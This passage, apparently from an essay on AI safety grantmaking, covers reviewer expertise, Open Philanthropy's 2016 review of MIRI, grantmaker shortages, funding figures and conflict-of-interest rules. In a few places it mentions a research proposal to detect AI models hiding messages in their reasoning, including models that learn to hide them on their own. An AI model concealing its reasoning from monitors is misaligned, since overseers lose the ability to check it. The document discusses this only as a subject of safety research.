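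AISI was stricter about equal access to information. It published general answers to applicants' questions instead of replying privately, and it stopped taking questions on 13 August, four weeks before the deadline. This prevented well-connected researchers from getting special guidance, but it also meant a newcomer with an unusual idea could not ask a grantmaker whether it was worth writing up. AISI offered individual help only after the first stage, when it had rejected seven in eight applicants.

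Both agencies also considered conflicts of interest when they chose reviewers, and AISI did so from the first stage. This shrinks the pool of available reviewers most in the narrowest subjects, as the count in the first section showed. AISI also required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could not lead a project, though it was willing to match some independent researchers with a host.

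Government audits mainly cover how teams spend the money. For example, AISI pays for staff only if records support the time they worked on the project. Checks like this can reveal that a team wasted its grant, but they are little help in judging whether the reviewers chose well, because they cover only funded projects.

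## What makes someone qualified to judge an alignment proposal

A funder choosing reviewers for alignment research has no standard credential to look for. A doctorate in computer science suggests that someone can check a proof or an experiment, but not that they can tell whether the result would make AI safer. Judging a proposal well takes at least four kinds of competence, and many people have only one of them: technical skill in the method, an understanding of the safety problem, good judgement about people and plans, and experience of grantmaking.

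### Four kinds of competence

Technical skill lets a reviewer see whether the method can work. For the encoded-reasoning proposal in the first section, that means knowing how to train the models, how much data the detector needs and which simpler detector it should beat. A machine-learning researcher with no interest in AI safety could judge all of this.

Understanding the safety problem means knowing how a failure would lead to harm and what would have to be true for the research to prevent it. For example, a detector for hidden messages might catch models that researchers deliberately trained to hide them, but miss a model that learned to do so on its own. Someone who has thought for years about deceptive AI might see that weakness at once, even if they have never trained a model.

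Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, distinguishes between whether a plan is sound on paper and whether the particular team will carry it out successfully. Someone may be qualified to judge the team but not the plan. For example, a former manager of the lead applicant may know that she finishes what she starts, but not understand the proposed method.

Grantmaking experience helps with the practical work of turning a proposal into a grant. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, mentions asking applicants to expand one part of a project and shrink another, or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. A program officer from a health foundation could do much of this without knowing how a language model works.

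Coefficient Giving listed familiarity with AI safety, technical literacy and good judgement as separate requirements in a late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. Published safety research is useful but not essential, and previous grantmaking is not on the list. Candidates for the most junior post might have only six months to two years of relevant experience, which could include a master's degree or a mentorship programme.

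Coefficient Giving has hired people with varied backgrounds. According to the *Coefficient Giving* page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, program officer Max Nadeau previously did machine learning research. Ben Bateman, the team's chief of staff, had spent six years at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped set up Open Philanthropy.

Teams that fund AI policy and the growth of the field ask for less technical knowledge. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement, says applicants need not be able to replicate a technical paper. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI policy team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university. He named four colleagues who had started this way and directed a lot of money in their first 18 months.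 That shows they could get grants approved, but it is weak evidence that they chose good grants.

The funder tests judgement directly. It told unsuccessful applicants by email that the candidates who stood out knew the field, proposed good projects to fund and reasoned well in a short written assignment. A commenter posted the email below Muehlhauser's article.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

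A funder can fill gaps in its knowledge by consulting other people. Open Philanthropy did this on an unusual scale in 2016, when considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s and had turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical and didn't fit into any academic subfield. Open Philanthropy therefore thought few people clearly had the background to evaluate it.

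At the funder's request, MIRI sent five recent pieces of work that it considered noteworthy. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was about reflective reasoning, the problem of getting a system to reason reliably about computations like its own. HOL is a formal logic that software can use to check proofs. The other four were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft called *Optimal Predictors*, and an unpublished result called logical induction.

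Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. For example, mathematics fixes every digit of pi, so standard probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 5" a probability of 0 or 1, even for a digit nobody has computed. A sensible reasoner with limited time would say 10%. MIRI wanted a theory of how to arrive at such estimates because it expected any advanced AI to face the same limits and doubted that people could make such a system safe without understanding how it reasoned.

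Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written works in detail. It also commissioned eight anonymous outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Two reviewed each of the papers on logical uncertainty, but only one reviewed the HOL paper, because people with the right background were particularly hard to find. That makes only seven reviews for eight reviewers. Logical induction got no outside review, since MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of the result and reviewed it.

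An email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) shows that the funder wanted different judgements from the two groups. Outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to obtain, and how much they mattered to subjects such as reasoning with limited computation. The advisors, rather than the outside reviewers, would judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. They would also judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own programme, setting aside whether the programme was a good one.

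This division of work was sensible because the professors had the technical skill but no particular reason to know the safety problem, which the advisors had studied. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme and its relevance to safety, and spoke often with its staff. Nick Beckstead, the lead investigator, looked into MIRI's management, staffing and budget. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors spent a day discussing what they had learned.

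Open Philanthropy's advisors concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. However, *Optimal Predictors* received very mixed reviews, and the HOL paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisors' view of the total output as roughly what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

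On relevance, the funder concluded that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of this, and some advisors thought a version of the research could be valuable if done well. But the advisors strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The most capable AI systems of the following decade came from deep learning, so that condition now looks more important than it may have seemed in 2016.

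Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave anything at all partly because it doubted its own verdict on MIRI's work. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when hardly anyone else did, and it was difficult to find people clearly qualified to judge the results. Of the advisors, Christiano had thought about the relevant questions longest and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy thought this might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem.

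Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had little to do with the five works. It credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, hoped the grant would bring more researchers into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Even after consulting twelve expert reviewers, it thought it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

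### MIRI's prediction and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI what it expected. MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion than the process allowed.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, also gave rough probabilities for the outside reviews. The last column shows how reviewers actually received the work.

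| Work | Bad | Middling | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressive, with gaps in the proofs |

Soares predicted the general tone correctly, but he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good outside review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer then found several problems in its proofs but suspected the authors could fix them. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a co-author published clarifications.

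In its public response, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. Its main defence was that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction, which it considered a more significant result. MIRI thought that if reviewers could not see that the papers were steps in the right direction, either it had explained them badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

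Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was very compelling by itself. One presented a method for assigning probabilities that respected logical relationships, so that two statements known to exclude each other could not both be likely. The other presented a method that learned from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi. MIRI was interested because the simple versions of the two methods seemed incompatible, and it had later found a way to combine their advantages. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result when he listed MIRI's best work. A reviewer who received just one of them had little chance of seeing why it mattered.

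Some of Soares's objections were technical. A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why the paper hadn't used a standard forecasting algorithm, and Soares replied that it contained an example built to show that algorithm failing. So even a reviewer who knew the method well enough to find real gaps in the proof could miss part of the argument.

His disagreement with the advisors was mostly about AI. He thought that aligning systems smarter than people would be very hard without a principled understanding of how those systems reason, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first. He guessed that these two beliefs explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'. A reader could not check either belief by going through the proofs.

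### What a review like this can show

MIRI's prediction raises a problem, because a negative review is no evidence if reviewers are equally likely to be unimpressed by good and bad work. Suppose a funder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has made real progress, and reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time when there is progress and 90% of the time when there isn't. A negative review should then lower the funder's estimate only slightly, to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%. If reviewers recognised real progress half the time, the same review would lower it to about 36%.

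These figures are invented, but they also show that a favourable review can be more informative than an unfavourable one. In the first pair, reviewers are impressed by 20% of work that makes progress and 10% of work that doesn't, so a favourable review raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. A favourable review mattered when Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2017, as a later section describes.

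A funder should still be careful about accepting this defence, because any group with weak results could predict that outsiders would fail to appreciate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a more specific reason in comments he wrote beforehand. He expected the techniques that would eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. If he was right, judging results by how hard they were to obtain would penalise the most useful ones. But trivial results look simple too, so a reviewer needs some other way to distinguish them from useful ones. Open Philanthropy took the prediction seriously and said it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers.

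The outside reviews were most useful on questions with checkable answers. The reviewers found real gaps in the proofs, which MIRI fixed. The professors could also compare the results with existing work in their subfields. Their opinions of the research programme as a whole deserve less weight. One professor was unexcited by MIRI's choice of problems and thought its researchers lacked a feel for computer science, but warned that this opinion should be taken with a huge grain of salt, having only glanced at a few of the other papers.

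The choice of papers also limited the exercise. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. This suited a decision about whether to fund more hiring, but made the papers a poorer guide to the best that MIRI could do. Soares thought a different paper, on a problem in game theory, had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, a higher chance than any paper in the table. Reviewers also saw only MIRI's work, so nobody knows how they would have rated five papers from another safety group under the same conditions.

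Above all, the review could not settle whether Agent Foundations would help make AI safe, because that depended on what future AI systems would be like and how hard they would be to control. The advisors were better able to judge this than the professors, but they were forecasting, and in 2016 no one had a track record of getting such forecasts right.

### The case for mainstream experience

None of the staff or reviewers in this account took part because they had worked at a conventional foundation. In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argued that this was a general weakness of AI safety funders. He had a grievance, because the major funders had turned his group down and it had run out of money, but he had also spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. In those competitions, independent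 judges scored applications against written criteria, and applicants could see the results.

He looked up the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. He found nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. A few had worked for mainstream charities in other roles, including one who spent a decade in a job that was probably mostly fundraising. He argued that this lack of grantmaking experience mattered more in AI safety than elsewhere because grantmakers could not easily learn from their results. A malaria funder can see whether cases fall, but an AI safety funder may never find out whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

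He also estimated that these teams had the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers but only five experts in political advocacy, which he thought helped explain why they favoured research. The ratio depends heavily on his weights, since he counted someone with about a year of political internships and side projects as 15% of an expert. But only one person on his list definitely had several years of political experience.

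One grantmaker worried that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if the funder counted meetings. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund didn't believe that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another grantmaker had once favoured estimating how much each grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses.

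Some good funds use formal criteria. AISI published five for the Alignment Project, and the homelessness competitions had a detailed scoring system. Written criteria would at least let applicants see what a funder cares about, and make it harder for a grantmaker to apply different standards to a friend's proposal. But they help most when what is being scored is easy to observe, such as whether a homelessness programme provided as many apartments as it promised. Open Philanthropy gave its outside reviewers four clear criteria in 2016, but the hardest question about MIRI remained unresolved.

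These funders have also long been sceptical of mainstream philanthropy. GiveWell's blog post *True Experts?* (2007), published nine years before the MIRI grant, saw no way to tell whether respected figures in philanthropy were real experts or an "old boys' club". The same challenge now applies to AI safety grantmakers, whose results are at least as hard to check.

The critic suggested that experienced grantmakers from other fields handle budgets, staffing plans and performance targets, while part-time advisors supply the knowledge of AI safety. Others in the field doubt that the work can be split so neatly. They think good grantmaking depends on knowledge of people and ideas that takes years to absorb, and that this knowledge matters most when a funder is creating new projects.

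Later hiring has come closer to what he wanted on policy experience. Open Philanthropy had already hired a governance expert in April 2025, before he wrote, but he thought judging a whole field's advocacy proposals would take more than one or two experts. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for people who had worked in government or think tanks, and for a strategist who had run or funded political campaigns on an issue. It did not ask for a background in mainstream foundations.

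### Staff as editors

Another suggestion, from a discussion among effective altruists about what counts as expertise, is that funders should work more like academic journals. A journal editor cannot be an expert on every paper, so they choose referees who are. A funder's staff would screen proposals and find specialists for each one: AI researchers for an AI project, philosophers for one in ethics, and a mixture for anything in between. The staff would not judge the science themselves, though some research experience would help them with both tasks.

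This would reduce the number of subjects a small staff has to master. It is also quite different from current practice at Coefficient Giving, which told applicants in its 2025 advertisement that it expected to rely heavily on grantmakers' own views about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas.

The MIRI review shows that an editor would still need to understand the purpose of the research. *Asymptotic Convergence* borrowed its setting from online learning, the study of algorithms that update their predictions as data arrive, and its reviewers judged it largely by that subfield's standards. One thought it should have used an existing framework. Soares had predicted this complaint, and replied that the usual simplifications would have removed the connection to the problem MIRI cared about. An editor who saw only a paper about online learning would have sent it to the same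 kind of referee and had no reason to question the referee's judgment.

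## How scarce reviewers are, and what the scarcity does

A funder needs people with time to read proposals, whether it judges them itself or sends them to specialists. In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, counted as full-time equivalents, but spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in closely related jobs raised the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

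Hazell thought these people had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and would direct more than a billion in 2026. Most of that comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025.

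Staff numbers have also risen, but it is hard to tell by how much. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest posted on LessWrong in July 2026, estimated that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's roughly 70 grant staff focused on AI safety. An updated version, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), put 43 of 119 grant staff on AI teams by 1 November. The count of grant staff rose by about 49 over that period, but Coefficient Giving's total staff grew by only about 37, so part of the increase probably comes from a change in how the compilers counted.

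If 43 people handle $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $23 million. Manifund also estimated staff numbers for other funders, this time including a share of operations and communications staff. The last column divides one estimate by the other.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Full-time-equivalent staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
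| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from several donors | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers only the people it has publicly named on its AI resilience team, and the foundation was hiring for 15 roles overall.

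Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value depends on the share price.

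Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could produce about $40 billion a year in donations to all causes. He could not predict how much would come to his organisation, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If 5% did, that would be $2 billion a year. If each grantmaker handled $23 million a year, the field would need nearly 90 more of them, which is more than Hazell thought existed in March.

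### The Long-Term Future Fund's workload

The Long-Term Future Fund had already had its own surge, more in applications than in money. Asya Bergal, its former chair, gave figures for 2020 and for the year to March 2023.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total awarded | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |

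Much of the growth came from accepting applications at any time instead of in fixed rounds. Bergal thought this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. But managers could no longer do their reviewing in a few busy weeks, and had to track many separate deadlines. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the field, collapsed in November 2022. More people applied to the fund, and each decision became harder because there was less money elsewhere.

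The year's 878 applications came to about 17 a week. If six managers had each worked six hours a week, they would have had roughly two hours for each application, including correspondence and paperwork. A single manager usually investigated each application, and one other person, often Bergal, checked the result. Bergal also assigned applications and chased deadlines, so decisions increasingly waited for her. Hiring made these delays worse at first, because new managers needed more of her time than experienced ones.

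Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for a response. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited far longer. Bergal changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadlines and suggest they also apply elsewhere.

Five managers also left the fund between June 2020 and mid-2023. Three had joined as permanent managers during that period, and the other two were earlier managers, including the previous chair. Those who remained discussed grants with each other less. The fund stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants, partly because managers were overwhelmed with applications.

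The share of applications the fund approved nearly doubled during this period, which could mean that managers became less strict or that better people applied. Bergal had no particular reason to think the quality of grants had fallen, but she did not compare the outcomes of earlier and later grants.

### Why the work is hard to staff

Most managers left to prioritise their main jobs. Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on fund work at all, and admitted that this made her a less persuasive recruiter. When the fund closed in 2026, its lead argued in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work or running organisations to develop deep views of their own. If he is right, the best judges are people who can spare only a few hours a week, and reviewing takes time away from their research.

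Part-time reviewers are also difficult to manage. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had no formal boss, so even conscientious people could fall behind on applications when their main jobs became busy. Full-time staff solve this problem but need supervisors. Hazell said the field was shortest of relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience, who could manage others and build teams. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, disagreed that grantmakers had to be senior, since several of his junior hires had done well. But he agreed that his team could take on only a limited number of junior hires before it needed more managers.

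Another reason funders are cautious about hiring is that a manager can read a researcher's draft before publication but has no equally quick way to find out whether a grantmaker has misjudged an applicant. Hazell thought this caution was reasonable, but said Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

80,000 Hours found only a handful of programmes that teach grantmaking, so funders partly rely on hiring from one another. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor, according to Manifund, and had announced no awards from two calls for proposals that it had planned to decide that summer. The delay may have had other causes, but the programme had only about two full-time staff, which left few people to cover his work.

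Hiring more grantmakers would not necessarily produce more scientific judgement. In 2019 one commenter on the forum post *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that senior specialists' time was the scarcest resource. A grantmaker who doesn't know the subject has to consult them, and junior specialists may hesitate to endorse an ambitious proposal. Another commenter replied that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the businesses they back, and do well by judging the founders. That argument seems right for a training programme or a conference, but it is less convincing for the encoded-reasoning proposal, because a capable team can still build a detector that doesn't work. More grantmakers would also mean more people asking the same few specialists for opinions.

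### What happens to proposals

At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. An applicant rejected for this reason may wrongly conclude that experts found the idea weak.

Delay can also end a project. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought the grant would probably not have happened if the funder had moved more slowly or had fewer staff. Another grantmaker said he looked for the information that would let him reject a proposal fastest, so that he could concentrate on the strongest ones. This spares weak applicants a long wait, but it gives an applicant whose good proposal has one odd feature less chance to explain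 it.

Some funders have stopped taking proposals. Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance projects in 2026 to give staff more time to plan new organisations and find founders for them. According to Manifund's bulletin, none of the five funders in the table above accepted general applications in November. Coefficient Giving still had calls in some areas, including training, events and new organisations. Astralis did not take unsolicited requests, Macroscopic left most of them unanswered, and the OpenAI Foundation had no way to apply for AI safety funding. The encoded-reasoning team would have had to try smaller funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Lightcone Commons. Staff shortages explain only part of this, because some of these funders prefer to find projects themselves.

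A funder that can't evaluate the work may judge the applicant's reputation instead. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes a new organisation that reached the interview stage with one funder, which then turned it down. The funder explained that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects, so it relied more on the strength of references. Another applicant was promised a decision in November, then December, then after the holidays, and was still waiting when the post appeared. Both anecdotes come from an anonymous author who knew some of the founders.

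FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, made this kind of filter a formal rule. Its *Grantmaking* page announces a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy that would consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records. FAR.AI explained that it had limited capacity to evaluate applications, and it planned public calls later. The four grants it lists all went to university researchers, for projects such as testing language models against attacks. Nomination shifts the first stage of review to people outside the organisation, and it excludes good researchers whom none of them knows.

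Scarcity of reviewers also favours large grants. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a LessWrong post from July 2023, compared two funders' AI safety grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. The commenter suggested that a million-dollar grant to a known organisation may take no more administrative work than a $10,000 grant to an individual. A funder with plenty of money and little staff time can therefore give out far more per hour of work by backing organisations it already knows.

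Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving had made to reduce catastrophic risks by September 2026 were made that year, including $160 million for Irving's nonprofit, Resolution. The funder has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, received approval for an initial $10 million towards an institute 12 days after he first spoke with the funder. Applicants get quicker answers, but fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

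### When money was the limit

In 2019, *EA is vetting-constrained* estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations could have used money that donors were willing to give if funders had had time to vet them. But a manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up effective altruism, said the fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have vetted more. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought the diagnosis was roughly right but incomplete. In the grantmaker's view, the easy grants had already been made, and those that remained needed more work because the team was inexperienced or the case for the project was confusing.

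In July 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that money was the constraint, based on grantmakers' accounts of having more promising applications than they could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund confirmed in the comments that it needed money. Open Philanthropy staff, however, had told another commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money out fast enough. Someone else doubted this, because Open Philanthropy had also raised its standards after FTX collapsed, citing the loss of funding in the field. The simplest explanation is that small funds were short of money, while the largest funder was short of both money and grantmakers.

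Small funders can still run out of money before they run out of reviewer time. grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded.

### The dispute of 2026

In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. He expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year. People who replied questioned whether the shortage was real and, if so, whether Coefficient Giving had created it.

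The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations, including MATS and the AI testing group METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He had served as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recruits investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this worked, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that if good grantmaking was too hard for temporary evaluators, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing harm and should stop.

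Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or the extra work might fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. It might also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for an investigation. Another commenter pointed out that almost all of Alexander's five had received Coefficient Giving money, most of them within the past year.

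The last two of Muehlhauser's reasons are examples of the shortage, and Alexander's proposal could help with them. A temporary evaluator could probably decide whether a well-known organisation should get a larger budget. Muehlhauser's best objection was that outsiders lack private information. He had doubts about some Survival and Flourishing Fund grantees because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have funded them. One reader sensibly replied that Coefficient Giving could share some of its information with the fund.

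Later that year, twelve temporary, part-time evaluators, called Recommenders, recommended $63 million in grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, more than twice the top of the fund's advance estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, provided $29 million of this. The organisers acknowledged delays and confusion in the round, and it is too early to know whether the grants were good.

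To measure the shortage, another commenter estimated that there are 28 AI safety workers for each grantmaker. He extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 workers and assumed 50 grantmakers. If a typical organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker would be responsible for fewer than three organisations. He thought even that was too high, since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants.

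A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use, because what mattered was how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The critic was unconvinced, since almost anyone might count as a potential worker. He added that perhaps some grantmakers should do the research themselves if they had more money than good projects.

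The ratio misses a large part of the work because it counts people who already have jobs in the field and leaves out unsuccessful applicants, whose proposals also have to be read. The Long-Term Future Fund received more than three applications per grant in its busiest year, and AISI's Alignment Project received more than 13 per grant. But the critic was right that a shortage of good projects can look like a shortage of grantmakers. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field most lacks organisations able to use the money.

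Muehlhauser also expected his new recruits to spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations, which takes far longer than responding to applications. The shortage he described was therefore only partly a shortage of reviewers, but it still affected applicants, because the staff who might have read their proposals were busy with other work.

Someone else asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly. One reply said that AI safety funders were already less rigorous than a year earlier, and Coefficient Giving's shorter investigations support this. How much more a funder can safely cut depends on which problems reviewers were catching in the extra hours. No AI safety funder has published a comparison of quick and thorough reviews of the same proposals. Faster review also wouldn't reduce legal and administrative work, which grows with the number of grants.

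The angriest replies came from job applicants. Muehlhauser had said that his organisation extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, but its later rejection email mentioned more than 1,500 applications. When commenters asked why it didn't hire the runners-up, Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but wouldn't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers' time was scarce too. Receiving that many applications doesn't prove that many of the applicants could do the job, but it does make the shortage partly a matter of choice, since Coefficient Giving sets the standard and decides how many managers to hire. In September 2026 it still called staff time the main limit on its work, and in mid-October its careers page listed no open roles.

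## Personal, financial and institutional conflicts of interest

In the first section's example, 20 people understood encoded reasoning, but the NSF's rules would have disqualified ten of them because of their ties to the applicants. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it gives the reviewer a stake in the outcome.

Personal ties include family, romance, close friendship and sharing a home, as well as old quarrels, which can make a reviewer too harsh. A reviewer has a financial tie if the grant could make them richer or poorer, for example because they own shares in a company that plans to sell the detector. Institutional ties come through an organisation, such as an employer, a board or a rival group seeking the same funding. These kinds often overlap. For example, a reviewer married to the lead applicant also has a financial interest in her salary. Someone who favours the team's approach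 for purely intellectual reasons has no conflict of interest in this sense, and the next section covers that case.

A funder can ask a reviewer who has a tie to an applicant to tell colleagues about it, to tell the public, or to withdraw from the decision (recusal). Colleagues who know about a friendship can discount the reviewer's enthusiasm. Public disclosure lets donors and rejected applicants do the same, though usually after the decision and with some loss of privacy. Recusal keeps the reviewer from voting, and strict versions also exclude the reviewer from the discussion, so the funder may lose what the reviewer knows.

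### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy

Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, drafted unusually specific conflict-of-interest rules with his colleagues and asked the public to comment. In *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020), he expected many of the fund's grants to go to people its managers already knew. He therefore wanted few ties to require recusal, and proposed disclosing the rest to compensate.

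| Manager's tie to the applicant | Recusal | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Yes | To colleagues; recusals generally stay private |
| Close family | Yes | To colleagues; recusals generally stay private |
| Substantial relationship that ended over a year ago (roughly, more than three dates or two weeks) | No | Public, if the fund makes the grant |
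| Partner of the applicant's partner | No | Public, if the fund makes the grant |
| Housemate | No | Public, if the fund makes the grant |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them for money | No | Public, if the fund makes the grant |
| Close friend (about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group, over the past year) | No | Yes, audience not specified |
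| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work | No | Yes, audience not specified |
| Manager is assessing the applicant for an unrelated job or grant | No | Yes, audience not specified |
| Ordinary friend | No | Not required |

These rules are much looser than the NSF's. In the encoded-reasoning example, the NSF's list left three reviewers. Under the draft, the four recent co-authors, the PhD supervisor and the close friend could also have voted after disclosing their ties, bringing the total to nine.

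The draft also listed circumstances in which managers should consider disclosing a tie even if no rule required it. These included a history of arguments with the applicant on social media, a large favour, an intense shared experience such as a week-long silent retreat, and a job at a competitor of the applicant's organisation. Another was that the manager expected to find it unusually hard to say no.

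A separate draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism covered jobs and money. It treated an organisation as a manager's own if the manager worked or volunteered there, had been employed there in the past 12 months, expected to join it, sat on its board or had a substantial financial interest in it. The same applied if the organisation employed the manager's partner or a close relative. Managers could not propose grants to their own organisations or take part in decisions on those grants, except to argue against them.

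Some commenters thought the explicit references to sex and drugs would put donors off. Habryka replied that romantic relationships were the source of more than half of the specific conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, and that the organisations' vaguer policies had done almost nothing about them. That is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason to name such relationships explicitly.

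### The case against frequent recusal

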